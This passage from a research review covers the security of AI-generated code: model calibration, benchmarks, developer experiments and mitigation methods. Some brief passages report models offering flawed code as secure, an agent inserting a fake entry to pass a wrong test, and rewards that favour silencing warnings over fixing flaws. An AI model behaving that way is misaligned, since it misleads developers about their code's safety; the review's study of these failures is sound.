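Whether the labels are correct also depends on facts outside the code. For example, one line that opens a phone's camera is labeled as a violation of two GDPR articles. The reason given for Article 6 is that the code doesn't verify a lawful basis, although the researchers acknowledge that they wouldn't have noticed a consent form elsewhere in the program. The reason given for Article 32, which covers security, is that the code doesn't document the processing. But the duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30, and a company can meet it with a document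 separate from the code.

### Can models judge their own work?

A model's confidence in its code would be useful if it were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the programs it rates 80% likely to be secure really are. Siddiq and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models wrote 36,000 Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. In a separate request, each model estimated the probability that its program was secure, assuming the program worked. The researchers then ran functional tests and attacks on the programs.

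They measured calibration by sorting the programs into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that was actually secure. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{secure share}(B_i) - \text{average confidence}(B_i)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ᵢ| is the number of programs in group *i*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a model rates 50 programs at 90%, of which 30 are secure, and another 50 at 60%, of which 20 are secure. The differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so the error is 0.25.

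| Model | Working and secure | ECE | Rated at least 80% but insecure (share of all programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

All three models were overconfident. If a developer had accepted only the programs that GPT-4o mini rated at 80% or more, about 70% of them would have been insecure or broken, even if every secure program was in that group. The paper's discussion puts this figure at about 33%, but that is the share of all programs that were both highly rated and insecure.

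Part of the error occurs because the models assumed the code worked when they estimated its security, whereas the researchers counted any program that failed its functional tests as insecure. Among working programs only, the error fell to 0.29 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen and to 0.15 for Gemini. These errors are still too high for a model to approve its own code.

Asking the models to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number had mixed results. It cut GPT-4o mini's error to about 0.1 at the settings that make its answers most varied, but raised Gemini's error to 0.70 at the setting that makes its answers least varied.

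The models did worse when they had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects, with an average error of about 0.7. Many of the patches again failed to build and so counted as insecure. Among patches that built, the error was about 0.5 for all three models. These models are old or small by late 2026 standards, so the study doesn't show how well the strongest current models would judge their own code.

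### Finding flaws on request and writing them unasked

Current models are good at finding and repairing some flaws when asked. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has 60 tasks in which an agent must find an input that crashes a program and 56 in which it must repair a known flaw. In November 2026, a model listed as Wonder had the best score, 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98%.

Yet the same models often write insecure code when nobody mentions a specific flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31% on CyberBench, but only 20.1% of its solutions in Endor Labs' test were both functional and secure. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.42% and 36.9%. Several differences between the tasks could explain this:

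- **The goal.** On CyberBench, the agent knows that there is a flaw and has nothing else to do. An agent building a feature has to notice by itself that security matters while it tries to make the feature work. GPT-4o, for example, repeatedly offered its faulty redirect code as secure, but found and fixed the problem once Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned "open redirect risks".
- **The feedback.** An agent looking for a crash can run the program and see whether it crashed. For repairs, it also receives the crashing input and a report on the memory error. An agent building a feature usually sees only the results of functional tests.
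- **The type of flaw.** Most CyberBench tasks involve memory errors, which one run can expose. The flaws in SusVibes include missing permission checks and timing leaks, which don't crash anything.
- **The standard for success.** Finding one crashing input solves a CyberBench search task, whereas code has to resist every attack in the security tests, and ideally all others.

Knowing what to look for can't be the whole explanation. When Zhao and colleagues told an older agent which type of weakness to avoid, most of its working solutions were still insecure. The feedback may matter more, since a crash report often shows the agent where the code is wrong. Researchers could test this by asking an agent to review a feature it has just finished, with and without a way to try attacks, and counting the flaws it finds and its false alarms.

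CyberBench doesn't show how well a model would review ordinary code, because it includes no flawless programs to test for false alarms. In a 2025 comparison, *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, the traditional tools CodeQL and SonarQube had the lowest share of false alarms, and the language model DeepSeek V3 had the highest. Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of a US government competition for AI security tools, says in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that such tools found and patched complex flaws better than expected. But he also calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

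The CyberBench scores are also imperfect measures of skill. Vals AI counts safety refusals as failures, which may be why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.07%. And a repair can pass by blocking the crash in one place, even if the project's maintainers chose a broader fix.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification avoids the main weakness of testing, which is that nobody can try every input. A developer writes a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every input, and software checks each step. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

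Some specifications, such as "never read outside the memory set aside for a list", apply to almost any program, so tools can look for violations without knowing what the program is for. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study by Tihanyi and colleagues, who applied formal verification to 331,000 C programs from nine models and found that at least 62% were vulnerable.

Formal methods can also handle hyperproperties. To prove that a login function doesn't leak usernames through its timing, a verifier can treat two copies of the function as one program, give them the same input but different lists of accounts, and show that both always take the same number of steps. The proof doesn't cover timing effects outside its model, such as a processor fetching recently used data faster.

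The message log shows what a proof leaves open. The repaired function removes the two characters `\r` and `\n` from each message, and it would be easy to prove this:

$$\text{for every message } m:\quad \text{clean}(m) \text{ contains neither } \texttt{\textbackslash r} \text{ nor } \texttt{\textbackslash n}$$

The proof would cover every possible message, which no set of tests could do. But Python's `splitlines()` function starts a new line at several other characters, including the form feed, which was once used to tell printers to begin a new page. If the program that displays the log uses `splitlines()`, an attacker can still forge an entry with a form feed. The proof would still be correct, but its specification would be wrong for that system.

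The same proof doesn't establish whether the company may store Anna's email address. A developer could add a specification that the program deletes every message after seven days, and prove that the program meets it. But no proof about the program can show that seven days is the right period, or that the company's backups follow the same rule if the specification doesn't mention them.

A specification is often much shorter than the code, so it can be easier to review. Someone who can't follow a deletion program may still notice that "seven days" in the specification should be "thirty". That safeguard is lost if an assistant writes both the code and the specification from a vague request and nobody reads either. The proof may then show that the two agree even though both leave out the same requirement.

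## Do developers notice when generated code falls short?

Developers often don't notice when generated code falls short. None of the 44 professional developers in the 2026 Copilot experiment produced a fully secure program, but in 70% of cases the developer believed afterwards that the solution was secure. That share was the same with and without Copilot. In an older experiment, people with an assistant were more confident and wrote less secure code than people without one, so it is still unclear whether assistants make developers less watchful or whether most already paid little attention to security.

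### The first experiments

To measure how an assistant affects people's code, researchers have to give it to some participants and not others. Two teams published the first security experiments of this kind in 2022 and reached different conclusions. Both used models that are now long out of date.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a series of short tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 could also send requests to Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, while the other 14 could not. The table shows the share of each group that wrote a secure program, and the share whose program was also fully correct.

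| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Correct and secure, with assistant | Correct and secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

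In the folder task, the program had to refuse any file outside `/safedir`. Codex often wrote code that checked only whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes this check, but `..` means "go up one level", so the file is outside the permitted folder. One participant explicitly asked Codex for the restriction, received this check and submitted it.

The evidence that the assistant made people's code less secure is weaker than the table suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so the signing result compares one person in 33 with three in 14. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for training and experience, people with the assistant had roughly half the odds of giving a secure answer, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against a threshold of 0.05). No single task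 showed a significant effect after they adjusted for background and for running several tests.

On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident than the control group that their answer was secure. Within the assisted group, people who trusted the AI more tended to write less secure code. In the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI to produce secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. Trust may not have caused the flaws, since people who know little about security may both trust the tool more and miss more flaws.

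Some participants checked whether the code worked, but not whether it was secure. One received code for signing messages, added a missing library and wrote tests to check that signing worked. The participant submitted the program when it passed, but the code was insecure.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little difference in severe security flaws between code written with and without an AI assistant. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and can easily leave openings for attackers. Half the students had an autocomplete tool modelled on Copilot. The researchers counted a flaw as severe if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types.

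They didn't try to show that the two groups were equal. They tested whether they could rule out a rate of severe flaws per line more than 10% higher in the assisted group ($\mu_A$) than in the control group ($\mu_C$):

$$\mu_A > 1.1\,\mu_C$$

They could rule it out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly missed the usual threshold for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The result also depends on counting flaws per line of code. The assisted students averaged 2.21 severe flaws per compiled function, slightly more than the 2.09 for unassisted students.

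The students wrote 63% of the flaws in the assisted group's code, and 36% came from the tool's suggestions. These shares are close to the proportions of code that each contributed, so the tool was about as error-prone as the students. However, the students often left the tool's mistakes in their code. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error that ended up in 24 students' programs, and in 17 of those programs it first appeared in a suggestion.

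Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Students make memory mistakes in C with or without help, whereas in Perry and colleagues' tasks the assistant often supplied an unsafe library or method that a person searching the web might not have chosen. Perry and colleagues' participants could also request a complete solution and had minutes for each task, while the students in the C study received a few lines at a time and had two weeks. The language or the kind of task may also matter, because Perry and colleagues' C task was the only one in which the assisted group didn't have the lower share of secure programs. But none of that group's secure C programs did everything the task required.

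### Professionals with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* tested a newer tool, Copilot running GPT-4o, with working developers. The researchers recruited 44 people with at least a year of Java experience through a freelancing website and told them their code would be assessed for both functionality and security. Each developer did one of two tasks with Copilot and the other without AI, so 22 people worked on each task in each condition.

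The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. A secure program has to use a current version of the encryption protocol and check that the server's certificate is genuine and belongs to the server it meant to reach. The second task was to complete a program that counts a user's unread Gmail messages. The program used OAuth, which lets people give a program access to their account without sharing their password.

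| Result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Connection: outdated or unspecified protocol version | 19 | 18 |
| Connection: accepts any certificate | 2 | 1 |
| Connection: never checks the server's name | 22 | 22 |
| Gmail: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Gmail: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
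| Gmail: sends data unencrypted | 2 | 0 |

Copilot helped a great deal with functionality but hardly improved security. All the Gmail programs that the researchers analysed lacked several protections, including `state`, a value that ties Google's reply to the request that prompted it, and PKCE, which lets a program prove that it made the original request for access.

No participant wrote a fully secure program, so the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes such programs rarer. It can only compare how many people had each flaw with and without Copilot, and those counts differed by two people at most.

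Although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, only seven of the 44 mentioned it to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review of the finished Gmail program, received several recommendations and left without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got a program with all three connection flaws. In a second request, this developer asked Copilot to double-check the code, and it fixed the certificate flaw.

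After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Across both tasks, they agreed in 31 of 44 answers with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. They expressed explicit doubt in three answers with Copilot and eight without, but that difference was not statistically significant. Developers were therefore about equally overconfident with or without Copilot. Some may have applied a looser standard than the researchers, who called a program insecure if it lacked a single check.

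### Storing passwords with and without a reminder

Password storage is a useful test because the correct method is well known. A website should store a hash rather than the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password. Before hashing, the program should add a salt, a random value that gives two people with the same password different hashes.

For *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelance developers between February and June 2024 to write the registration function for a social network. They divided the developers into four groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. All 80 were free to use AI, and 46 reported doing so. The table describes their first submissions. "Readable" includes passwords in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The industry standard is a score of at least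 six out of seven on the researchers' scale.

| Added instruction | Stored readable passwords | Met the industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Store the password securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

One sentence about security raised the share of people who met the standard from 10% to 48%. It worked about as well for people who were also told to use AI. Nobody met the standard in the group that was told to use AI without any mention of security.

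Lack of ability explains only some of the failures. The researchers asked everyone whose code stored passwords in readable form to make the storage secure. In the two groups without a security instruction, 16 of these 32 people then met the standard, with whatever tools and websites they used.

Others never recognised the problem. Six people declined to change their submission, and several of them believed that Base64 or the database had already protected the passwords. Developers also seem to misjudge what they would do without being asked. Of the 40 who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it, but only six of the 40 who didn't receive it used any hashing in their first submission.

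It is less clear whether using AI improved security. In the group with both instructions, people who used AI scored significantly higher than those who didn't. But the seven non-users had disregarded the instruction to use AI, and six of them had also stored readable passwords despite the security instruction. The difference in scores may therefore reflect how closely people followed instructions rather than an effect of AI.

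Yardim and colleagues had run a smaller version in a laboratory in 2023, recording and then interviewing 21 computer science students. Those who ignored security mostly said they had wanted to get the program working first or hadn't realised the task required security. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a secure hashing method, to one student, along with several functional suggestions. The student adopted everything except bcrypt, and later said they would have stored the password securely if a company had set the task.

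Other students started with secure code but weakened it because it was inconvenient to use. ChatGPT gave one student a secure example using bcrypt, but the student couldn't get the necessary library to load. The student told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked how to hash a password. ChatGPT returned a simpler method without a salt, which scored two out of seven. The new code did hash the password, and nothing in the running program showed that it was less secure.

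Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI on security, but only two checked every piece of generated code before using it.

### From preventing flaws to looking for them later

Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants change when developers think about security. A programmer writing a function by hand can consider attacks at each step. With an assistant, the programmer describes what the function should do and considers security only when the code is ready to review, if at all. They call this a shift from preventive to reactive security.

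The evidence comes from interviews and from coding sessions in which 14 of the 15 engineers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could add a function for updating user profiles, start a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different people's files when several arrived at once. None of the tasks mentioned security.

Most engineers in the sessions did not look for flaws at the review stage either. Only two of the 14 found a security problem that wasn't mentioned in the task. One noticed that the profile function let any user edit anyone's profile, and the other asked the assistant what security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The finding that nobody mentioned security in a first request is less certain than it looks, because the paper also reports in one place that only 12 of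 the 14 left it out.

The researchers found no reliable difference among engineers who started work before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, and after 2023, but each group had only four to six members and nobody had more than five years' experience. Three of the six engineers in the earliest group reportedly had only two or three years' experience, which seems inconsistent with starting before 2022.

The sessions with 15 people can show that a behaviour exists, such as leaving a known security concern out of a request, and suggest why it happens, but not how common it is. Even if the 14 engineers had been a random sample, the share of all engineers who would find such a problem could be from about 2% to 43%.

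The study also can't establish that a shift took place, because everyone in the sessions used AI and there was no comparison group. Its account of how engineers used to work comes from their own recollections and from earlier research. One engineer said that "security considerations take a backseat" when he uses AI tools. He may be right about himself, but people don't always remember accurately how careful they used to be.

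### How much code can people review?

Relying on review for security requires reviewers with enough time, and Sandoval and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much a thorough review takes. Three researchers read the 58 students' programs and five that the model had written alone, marking every flaw. They spent 22 hours working together, or 66 person-hours, which is roughly an hour of expert time per program. The students' programs averaged about 265 lines. An ordinary reviewer wouldn't need to record every flaw, but would also have other work to do.

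Assistants give reviewers more code to read. The assisted students submitted 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe flaws, while the control group submitted 139, containing 290. The number of severe flaws per function was nearly the same, but a reviewer would have had to find 56% more flaws in the assisted students' code.

Several engineers told Bappy and colleagues that they review code for production carefully and are more lenient with internal or experimental code. This saves time but is risky if a prototype later goes into use. The researchers also observed that engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, and the tool did not mark the difference.

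These studies don't show how many flaws reviewers miss as the amount of code grows. To measure this, researchers would have to vary the amount of code and count how many known flaws reviewers find. Counting the changes a team later withdraws wouldn't be a good substitute, because a team withdraws a change only when somebody has noticed a problem.

### Less vigilance, or the same neglect as before?

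The evidence that assistants make developers less vigilant comes mainly from Perry and colleagues, whose assisted participants were more confident despite doing worse on most tasks. Some engineers also say that they or their colleagues have become less careful. However, the Copilot experiment, which involved professionals and a more recent model, found the same number of confident answers with and without the tool.

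There is good evidence that developers neglected security long before they had AI assistants. Yardim and colleagues took their password task from a 2017 study in which Naiakshina and colleagues gave it to 20 students. None of the students working without security instructions stored passwords securely. In the newer results, too, most people leave security out until someone asks for it. Horstmann and colleagues observed something similar with privacy, when developers left a user's data in the backups even though they knew it had to be removed.

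The evidence therefore better supports long-standing neglect of security as the reason developers don't ask for it or notice when it is missing. Assistants could still make developers somewhat less vigilant, but a study can't detect much of a decline if hardly any of its participants pay attention to security without an assistant. These studies also included few security specialists or very experienced programmers, who have the most vigilance to lose.

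An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving reviewers identical programs with known flaws, telling half that an assistant wrote the code and the other half that a colleague did, and counting the flaws each group finds. Any difference would come from how people treat AI-written code, because the code would be the same.

Assistants can increase the harm even if developers are exactly as careless as before. In the Gmail task, 12 of the 22 people without Copilot failed to produce a working program, compared with only two people with Copilot. The number of insecure programs that worked well enough to release rose from 10 to 20.

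## Which aids reduce the failures, and what do they cost?

Several aids make generated code more secure on small tasks, but many also break some programs. One system, which looks up likely weaknesses and tests its own code, raised the share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs that were both functional and secure from 81% to 92%. Other aids removed most security warnings but left developers with fewer usable programs. None of the experiments gave an assistant facts that exist only outside the repository, and they barely tested privacy.

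### Safe defaults in libraries and frameworks

Developers don't have to ask for protection that a library already provides. Santos de Moura and colleagues found an example in programs that check signed tokens. After a user logs in, a website can give the browser a token that identifies the user and carries a signature computed from a secret key. The program has to check the signature and should accept only the signing algorithm that the site uses. This check was flawed in 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs, but only 4% of the working Python programs.

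The flawed programs used the right key but accepted any algorithm from the same family. The Python library makes this mistake difficult because it won't decode a token unless the program names the permitted algorithms:

```
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

Python can be less safe than JavaScript. In tasks that involved reading YAML, a text format often used for settings, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The JavaScript library is safe by default, but the starting code in Python imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. The one in five that called `yaml.safe_load` instead were all secure.

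Some of these rates come from only one or two tasks, and the languages differ in more than their defaults. A better test would change the default in one library and give the same models the same task again. Safe defaults require almost no extra effort from the developer, but library maintainers who tighten a default may break older programs that depend on the old behavior.

Frameworks, which provide the basic structure of an application, may have a similar effect. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared versions of the same web application built by Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4). Each agent built it three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript one. On 25 tests of stated requirements, the FastAPI versions scored 92% or 96%, while the Next.js versions scored between 56% and 92%.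 FastAPI has built-in tools for validating input, handling uploads and controlling which other websites may call the application. In Next.js, the agents had to write or configure these parts themselves. Two of Claude Code's three upload functions accepted `.exe` files, although the request allowed only `.csv` and `.json`.

Ong and Vikati attribute about half the difference to FastAPI's built-in tools, but their method is too weak to support a precise figure. Their results table marks all six Next.js applications as functional failures, so some may have lost points for being broken rather than insecure. Their report is also inconsistent about the number of sessions and about whether the password test accepted Codex's hashing method. That test accounts for the whole difference between the two agents on FastAPI, so the study can't rank them. The study more reliably shows that none of the 12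 applications limited repeated login attempts or set the three security headers the tests checked for. The requests had mentioned neither protection.

### Looking up security knowledge

If the developer leaves out a requirement, the assistant may be able to look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant material and adds it to the request. The search is difficult because a request for a feature rarely includes security terms. For example, someone who asks for a function that stores a browser header is unlikely to mention line breaks.

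Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, get around this by having the model write a draft and searching with that. Their collection comes from 704 real vulnerabilities and the fixes for them. An LLM condensed these into guidelines for each weakness type, and another program cut the code examples from about 90 lines to 17 by removing lines unrelated to the flaw. Each new task then goes through four steps:

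1. The model writes a draft of the program and explains how an attacker might exploit such code.
2. Software uses the explanation and the library functions in the draft to choose the four most likely weakness types.
3. Within those types, it finds the corrected code example that best matches the draft.
4. The model writes the program again with the example and the matching guidelines in the request.

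Shi and Zhang compared RESCUE with five other aids on 94 security-sensitive tasks, using functional tests and CodeQL. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the same models without any aid. They tested SafeCoder and CoSec on three models each and the other aids on six.

| Aid | How it works | Rated secure | Functional | Functional and rated secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE | Retrieves guidelines and a short example | +9.4 | −2.7 | +6.3 |
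| SafeCoder | Trains the model on secure code | +7.3 | −7.9 | +1.5 |
| SecCoder | Retrieves the most similar secure example | +1.0 | −3.9 | −1.2 |
| Codexity | Repairs code after static analysis warnings | +6.1 | −7.4 | −1.7 |
| CoSec | Uses a small security model to steer the output | −3.1 | −9.4 | −5.2 |
| INDICT | Revises code after criticism from other models | +15.9 | −43.5 | −23.0 |

INDICT had by far the largest gain in security ratings, but it broke so many programs that developers would have been better off without it. RESCUE's gain doesn't depend on CodeQL, since it also appears in CWEval, which runs real attacks. On CWEval's Python, C and C++ tasks, RESCUE raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.8% to 65.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 51.5% to 56.4% for GPT-4o mini.

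The quality of the retrieved material matters a great deal. When Shi and Zhang supplied raw vulnerability records instead of condensed ones, one DeepSeek model's combined score fell from 65.6% to 55.6%, below the 59.7% it reached with no aid. On the three models they timed, the whole RESCUE process took 2.4 to 4 times as long as writing the draft alone.

### Tests that the assistant writes for itself

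Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, combine retrieval with testing in a system called SecGent. It selects five entries from the CWE catalogue that seem relevant to the task. A testing agent then writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists, and a coding agent writes the program without seeing them. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the error messages and can attempt up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it had failed and still passes any it had passed.

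They tested SecGent on all 119 CWEval tasks and used CWEval's own tests only for the final scores. The table gives percentages for single attempts. The first three columns of results are averages for four open models, and the last is for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | Functional | Secure | Both | Both, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 73.0 | 54.2 | 51.7 | 81.2 |
| Simple lookup of CWE entries | 69.5 | 70.4 | 61.9 | 86.6 |
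| CodeGuarder (retrieves vulnerable and corrected code) | 60.1 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 69.6 |
| AutoGen (a second agent reviews the code) | 79.1 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 87.9 |
| SecGent | 79.6 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 92.1 |

How much retrieval helped depended on the method. On the open models, simple lookup broke some programs but still raised the combined score by about ten points. CodeGuarder also improved security, but it broke so many programs that the combined score hardly changed. Both methods included an instruction to consider security, which the plain request lacked, so part of any gain may come from that instruction.

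One CWEval task shows how security advice can break a program. The function stores values for web headers and must block line breaks to prevent response splitting. With simple lookup, one model wrote a check that blocked line breaks but also accepted only a single language code, such as `en-US`. Browsers often send a list of preferred languages, so the function rejected values from ordinary visitors. With SecGent, the same model rejected only values containing line breaks.

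The tests contributed less than the retrieval. Sonnet 5.5 reached 89.4% before any repairs and 92.1% after them. Testing mainly helped by fixing programs that didn't work. Across all five models, repairs made 71 more programs both functional and secure, 66 of which had previously failed CWEval's functional tests.

Repairs also spoiled 11 programs that had been functional and secure, mostly because a generated test was wrong. In one case, the program had to list the contents of a folder, and the generated test wrongly required the list to include the folder's own name. The coding agent added a made-up entry with that name, so the program passed the generated test but failed CWEval's.

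Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with Claude Code on 48 of the tasks, running Sonnet 5.5 in both. When the request stressed functionality, 94.2% of Claude Code's programs worked, and 86.7% both worked and were secure. Asking for security as well raised that second share only to 87.9%, because fewer programs worked. SecGent reached 93.3% on the same measure. It needs up to nine model calls per program, four of them to find the CWE entries.

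Catalogue entries are less helpful when security depends on a project's own rules. Yu and colleagues tested CodeGuarder on features from real projects, where the share of attempts that were both functional and secure rose from 12.6% to 16.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. For access control, the share rose only from 2.0% to 3.1%. In the medical records task described earlier, only one of 18 attempts was secure. Some programs that followed CodeGuarder's general advice accepted anyone who had logged in, while others required administrator rights, which shut out the clinicians who needed access.

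### Security rules in a written specification

A team that knows its requirements can write them down once for the assistant to follow in every task. In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, Marri (2026) calls such a document a constitution and tests one on a banking application. This constitution contains 15 rules, each with a CWE number, a way to meet it and the reason for it. One rule requires a permission check on every access to a resource.

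The same developer built the application with Claude twice, once with the constitution and once without it. Static analysis and manual review found three weaknesses in the version built with the constitution and 11 in the other. Even with the constitution, Claude's first drafts included a database query open to injection and an account lookup that never checked who owned the account. The developer caught these by comparing the code with the constitution, then had Claude rewrite it, so part of the benefit may come from using the constitution as a review checklist.

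One pair of applications is very little evidence. The developer knew which version was supposed to do better, and Marri doesn't report whether both versions worked equally well. Writing the constitution took 16 hours, but the version that used it reached a secure state in four days instead of nine. Marri also reports 96% compliance when the request included only the three to five relevant rules, compared with 78% when it included all 15.

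Software can also find better wording for standing instructions by trying many versions. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that instructions produced this way reduced every type of weakness except code injection and missing authentication, but slightly lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. The researchers suspect that deciding where a login is needed depends on the design of the whole application, which a single-file program may not capture.

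### Feedback from static analysis

An analyser can check the code while the model is still writing it. In Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method, software runs the analyser Semgrep after each line. If Semgrep raises a warning, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a suggested fix to the request, and lets the model continue. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models they tested, on three sets of Python tasks.

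| Benchmark | Functional, before and after | Functional and secure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 96.3% → 82.2% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | 82.6% → 81.7% | 31.4% → 34.8% (not significant) |
| BaxBench | 65.9% → 48.0% | 38.9% → 28.6% |

RiskyPy suits this method because analysers raise warnings on most of its programs. On SecEvalPlus, they raise too few to give the model much guidance. The loss on BaxBench came mostly from the false alarm about accepting connections from any network address. Although instructed to put the task before the warning, the models removed the setting that the tests needed in 79 of 83 cases. Attacks succeeded against fewer applications, but only because many could no longer be reached.

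Neither of the two smaller models in the study improved significantly on any benchmark. Warnings helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, but often did harm when the model had to restructure the program.

Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unaided generation on RiskyPy. A conventional loop, which finishes the program before checking and repairing it, used 9.8 times as many and reached a similar score of 66.2%. Without an analyser, the model reached 63.5% by criticising and revising its own code, but this used 18.3 times as many tokens. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require static analysis.

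Static analysis produced no warnings on any of the 12 web applications that Ong and Vikati tested, including those that accepted forbidden files, so analyser feedback would not have improved them.

### Training models to write secure code

Training acts on the model itself, so the developer doesn't have to add anything to the request. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a functional score and a security score:

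$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

The security score, $R_{\text{sec}}$, falls when the analyser Bandit finds a problem. In the pilot experiment, Bandit found no problems, so $R_{\text{sec}}$ was always 1 and every program received the same 0.4 points for security. Identical security scores can't teach a model to prefer one program to another, so the pilot doesn't show whether such a reward makes code more secure.

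*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward based on warnings can also favour superficial changes that silence a warning but leave the flaw in place. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyser with a model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. A program earns a high reward only if it also keeps the structure of what the code-writing model wrote before the training, and very short or empty programs lose points. This discourages the code-writing model from deleting a feature to remove a flaw, but a program can keep its structure and still not work.

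Researchers have measured the effects of SafeCoder more clearly. It trains a model on examples of secure code rather than with rewards. When Shi and Zhang applied it to three models, the share of correct answers on ordinary programming tasks fell by an average of 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. For one DeepSeek model, the share fell from 39.5% to 14.8% on a benchmark of practical programming tasks. Peng and colleagues had also found that SafeCoder halved the share of an older model's programs that worked.

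### How separate scores hide broken code

Many methods look more effective in their original evaluations because researchers measured security and functionality on different tasks. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-tests three of them on a benchmark whose tests cover both. SVEN steers a model towards secure code with learned values placed before the request, SafeCoder retrains the model, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the code and the request until an analyser finds no problems.

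| Method | CodeQL rates it secure | Passes functional and security tests | Doesn't run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

An analyser usually has nothing to report about a program that does nothing, so broken programs can count as secure. Suppose that a share *s* of programs is rated secure and a share *f* works. The share *j* that is both can lie anywhere in this range:

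$$\max(0,\; s+f-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(s, f)$$

If 65% of programs are rated secure and 35% work, the share that are both secure and working could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. Researchers have to check both properties on the same programs to narrow that range. If they measure the two on different tasks, even this range doesn't apply.

Many of SafeCoder's attempts that were rated secure didn't produce a working program. It produced no program in 26.6% of attempts and one that didn't run correctly in another 37.0%, leaving 36.4% that worked. Since CodeQL rated 64.8% secure, at least 28 of those 65 percentage points must come from attempts without a working program.

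The re-evaluation doesn't show that SafeCoder made its model worse, because it didn't test the same model without SafeCoder's training. The models are also small and old. SafeCoder ran on CodeLlama 7B, which would probably have struggled with many of the tasks anyway. One result also looks wrong, because Tessa and colleagues report that 10.2% of SafeCoder's output passed both the tests and every analyser, but that only 3.0% passed the tests alone.

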